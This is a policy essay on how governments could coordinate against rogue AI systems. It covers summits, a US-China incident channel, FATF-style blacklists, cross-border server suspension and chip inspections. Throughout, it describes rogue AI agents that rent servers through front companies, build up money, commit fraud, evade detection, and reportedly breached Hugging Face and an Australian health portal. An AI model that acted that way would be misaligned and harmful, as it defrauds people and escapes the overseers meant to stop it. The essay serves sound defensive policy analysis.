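The next major opportunity for coordination is an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to arrive with agreed red lines. They also suggest that these countries make testing and audits a condition of AI companies' access to their combined markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their argument, reports that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the September call by late October. Britain also plans to make AI a prominent part of its G20 presidency in 2027.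 These are plans for discussions, and the threat of losing market access works only on companies that sell in those markets.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, thinks the diplomacy is a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that governments could enforce existing European law and hacking laws now. He is right about the timing, but existing law works by punishing a company or a person, so it can't be enforced against a system that has no operator.

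### The line between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a narrower agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

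Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, Arab48 reports, so the negotiators have something like rogue AI in mind. But as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

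The governments had promised another exchange by November, and the leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, but afterwards he reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. Neither VOA nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the incident channel has opened. The presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

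In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital.

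By either standard, a rogue system that quietly rented servers and built up savings would go unreported, even though that would be the best time to stop it. Governments also can't report an incident that nobody has detected. While OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing. And a government that receives an alert isn't obliged to switch anything off.

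### Peer review and blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) may be the most useful model for resource denial. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but it publishes standards, and officials from other countries visit each member to check whether its laws meet them and work in practice. A country that does badly can end up on the "grey list", or in the worst cases on the "black list", where North Korea has been for years.

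The FATF can't fine anyone, but a listing hurts a country because banks elsewhere become more suspicious of customers from there. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

A regime against rogue AI could copy nearly all of this. The standards would require cloud companies, server markets and cryptocurrency exchanges to find out who is responsible for each customer. Reviewers could try to rent a server under an invented name, which would reveal more than reading the law. If a country kept failing, chip-exporting countries could require a licence for every shipment to it. That would be a strong threat because few countries make advanced chips, but chips already in the country would keep working for years.

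A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, recommends borrowing a rule from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which members approve each country's assessment by consensus minus one, so the country under review can't veto criticism of itself. The former official also warns that international banking supervision works because the officials who meet have similar jobs at home, and that AI has no equivalent group. This is a real problem for a general AI agency but a smaller one for keeping rogue AI out of markets, because officials who supervise banks and exchanges already exist, and the FATF could add guidance on AI agents without anyone founding a new body.

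Peer review can prepare countries for a rogue AI system, but it is too slow to use as a response to one. The Financial Action Task Force extended its standards to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, and six years later fewer than a third of the countries it had assessed were largely compliant.

### Getting evidence from abroad

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which dates from 2001 and has about 80 parties, helps countries respond to crimes that cross borders. Each party must have a contact point that is available day and night. If police in Canada trace a fraud to a server in Romania, they can use these contact points to ask Romania to preserve the server's data before anyone deletes it. Romania then keeps the data for at least 60 days while Canada makes a formal request to see it.

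That formal request is the slow step. A 2014 review by the convention's own committee found that an answer normally took six to 24 months. In the growth example, ten copies become 10,000 well before an answer would arrive.

The convention is also meant for criminal investigations. If a rogue system has paid for its server with money from ordinary work, there may be no crime and so no basis for a request. An agreement on rogue AI could keep the convention's contact points and quick preservation of data, and add a power to suspend a server for, say, 72 hours at another country's request. The requesting country would have to show signs that the customer was a rogue system, and the provider could restore the service if an accountable owner came forward. Wrongful suspensions would cause fairly small losses, and a fund could compensate the customers.

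Russia, China and India are not parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia and China have signed a newer UN convention on cybercrime, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States did not sign it when it opened for signature in October 2025. The United States could therefore be unable to use either treaty to request Russia's help against an AI system that rented servers there.

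### Counting chips like plutonium

Under the IAEA's safeguards, countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with seals, cameras, samples and visits. The agency aims to detect within about a month if 8 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, the amount it considers enough for a bomb, has gone missing. Many countries have also accepted inspections of undeclared sites at 24 hours' notice.

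Chips resemble plutonium in some ways that make them easier to control. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and large numbers are hard to run in secret because ten thousand H100s draw about 12 megawatts before cooling. But while missing plutonium is evidence of a problem, a rogue system can run on chips that are exactly where their owner declared them. A model can also be copied for almost nothing, unlike plutonium.

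Inspectors would therefore have to check customers as well as chips, though not every customer. In the earlier example of a data centre where rogue agents occupied 41 of 5,000 servers, a random check of 100 servers would have a 56% chance of including at least one of the 41, and a check of 300 would have a 92% chance. This assumes that inspectors can tell from a customer's records that something is wrong, which a good front company would make difficult.

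Inspection needs far more consent than peer review does. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The United States and China seem unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the customer records of their largest data centres soon. Inspection could still work as a condition for selling chips to smaller countries, which have less power to refuse.

### Countries with a reason to cheat

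A country might shelter a rogue AI system because renting it computing power is profitable. Renting out computing power on the scale METR considers dangerous would bring in about $175 million a year. Suppose a third of that is profit, the system defrauds people around the world of $1 billion a year, and 1% of the victims live in the host country. The host would gain about $58 million and lose $10 million, so it would have no financial reason to close the system's account.

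A blacklist could reverse this calculation. By the IMF estimate, a $20 billion economy would lose about $1.5 billion in capital inflows. Lower inflows aren't the same as lost income, but few finance ministers would risk them for $58 million.

The threat of blacklisting would have little effect on a government that is already blacklisted. North Korea was on the black list when its hackers robbed Bybit, and its government could also release AI agents to earn money and deny any connection with them. However, North Korea has few advanced chips, so those agents would probably run on servers abroad, where other countries' identity checks still apply.

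### Rogue or directed?

If an AI agent attacks a power company in another country, the victims will want to know whether a government sent it. At first, even OpenAI didn't know that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own. VOA reports that Australia later found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an ally of the United States, Australia could ask whether the US government was involved. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by a company with close ties to the American government, and being told that a test had gone wrong would have sounded like an excuse.

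A government could also direct an attack and blame a rogue agent. Under international law, a state is responsible for attacks that it directs or controls. It also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states, although governments disagree about how far this applies online. The second rule is more practical here because a victim does not have to prove who gave the order. The victim can notify the state where the attack is coming from and see whether it acts.

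A government's failure to stop an AI agent's attack after being alerted is strong evidence that it directed the attack only if an innocent government could probably have stopped it. Suppose that governments direct one in five of these attacks. After an alert, an innocent government stops the attack within two days in 90% of cases, and a guilty one does so in 30%, to look innocent. If the attack continues past two days, the probability that the government directed it rises from 20% to 64%. But if the agent is hard to find and innocent governments succeed only half the time, the probability is just 26%, and retaliation would usually punish the wrong party. Shutdown powers and records of who rents each server would therefore help a government prove its innocence, which may persuade governments to adopt them more than the risk of rogue AI does.

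### Washington's reluctance, and other people's

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government also regards its lead over China as a safety measure, and Bessent called it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

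The American government restricts access to computing power when China is the target. Its November rule on remote access to chips gives foreign data centres a reason to identify their customers, which controls on rogue AI would also require. But China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and China is unlikely to help enforce customer checks that began as a way to keep Chinese companies out. It would be more likely to cooperate if the checks applied equally to customers from every country and the records stayed with the provider unless a court ordered otherwise.

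Open-weight models make it less important which countries have signed the declarations. The Paris signatories acknowledge the risk that people will remove a published model's safeguards but commit to nothing specific about it, since they also want to keep the benefits of open models. Developers can't recall a model once it has been published, whatever they agree among themselves. An agreement among the countries that host servers would work equally well wherever the model came from, which is another reason to prefer it.

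Critics also suspect that an international regime would suit the largest AI companies. The IPS Journal article complains that the Security Council's September meeting on AI featured the chief executives of the companies racing to build it, and that Bengio was the only speaker who represented neither the industry nor a member state. Licences and audits do cost small companies proportionally more. Customer checks at cloud companies could also put small companies at a disadvantage if a two-person hosting firm had to meet the same standard as Amazon, so the standard should depend on how much computing power a customer rents.

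The fear of surveillance is harder to answer. Human rights groups have objected to the UN cybercrime convention because governments could use it to demand evidence from abroad about a very wide range of offences. A government that wanted to silence an exile could claim that the AI agent publishing her newsletter was rogue and ask for its owner's name. An international regime could limit the damage by letting foreign governments request a short suspension of the agent, while only a court in the host country could release the owner's identity. The exile's newsletter might still go offline for three days at a bad moment.

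### Do rivals share an interest?

Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that countries should begin with the one danger they all face, an AI out of control. Governments disagree about free speech and labour markets, but none wants to lose power to a machine. She compares such an AI to an alien invasion, against which governments might put aside their feuds.

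The argument has some support. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel while competing fiercely over chips, and the channel is meant for the kind of danger Bayer describes. It would also be odd for either government to want a rogue system that obeyed neither of them.

Ransomware is a useful comparison for a few thousand rogue AI agents committing fraud, since nearly every country has victims. For years Russia tolerated gangs that attacked foreigners and left Russians alone. In January 2022 it arrested 14 suspected members of one gang, REvil, at the request of the United States. Six weeks later it invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation collapsed despite the two countries' shared interest in stopping ransomware.

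International coordination is also weakest when it would be most useful, while a rogue population is still small. At that stage most of the victims live outside any given country, and its government may prefer to collect rent from the rogue systems or watch a rival suffer. By the time every government feels threatened, the population may be too large and too well hidden to remove. Governments also rarely spend much on unlikely dangers, and Bayer herself considers this one unlikely.

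Even without trusting each other, countries have reason to check who rents their own servers. An agent on a Chinese server can rob Chinese companies, so the Chinese government gains from knowing who rents that server whatever the Americans do. Judging by Epoch's proportions, if the United States and China each checked customers at home, they would cover about 90% of the computing power. The remaining 10% would still be far more than a rogue system needs, but most of it is in countries that buy their chips from the United States or China.
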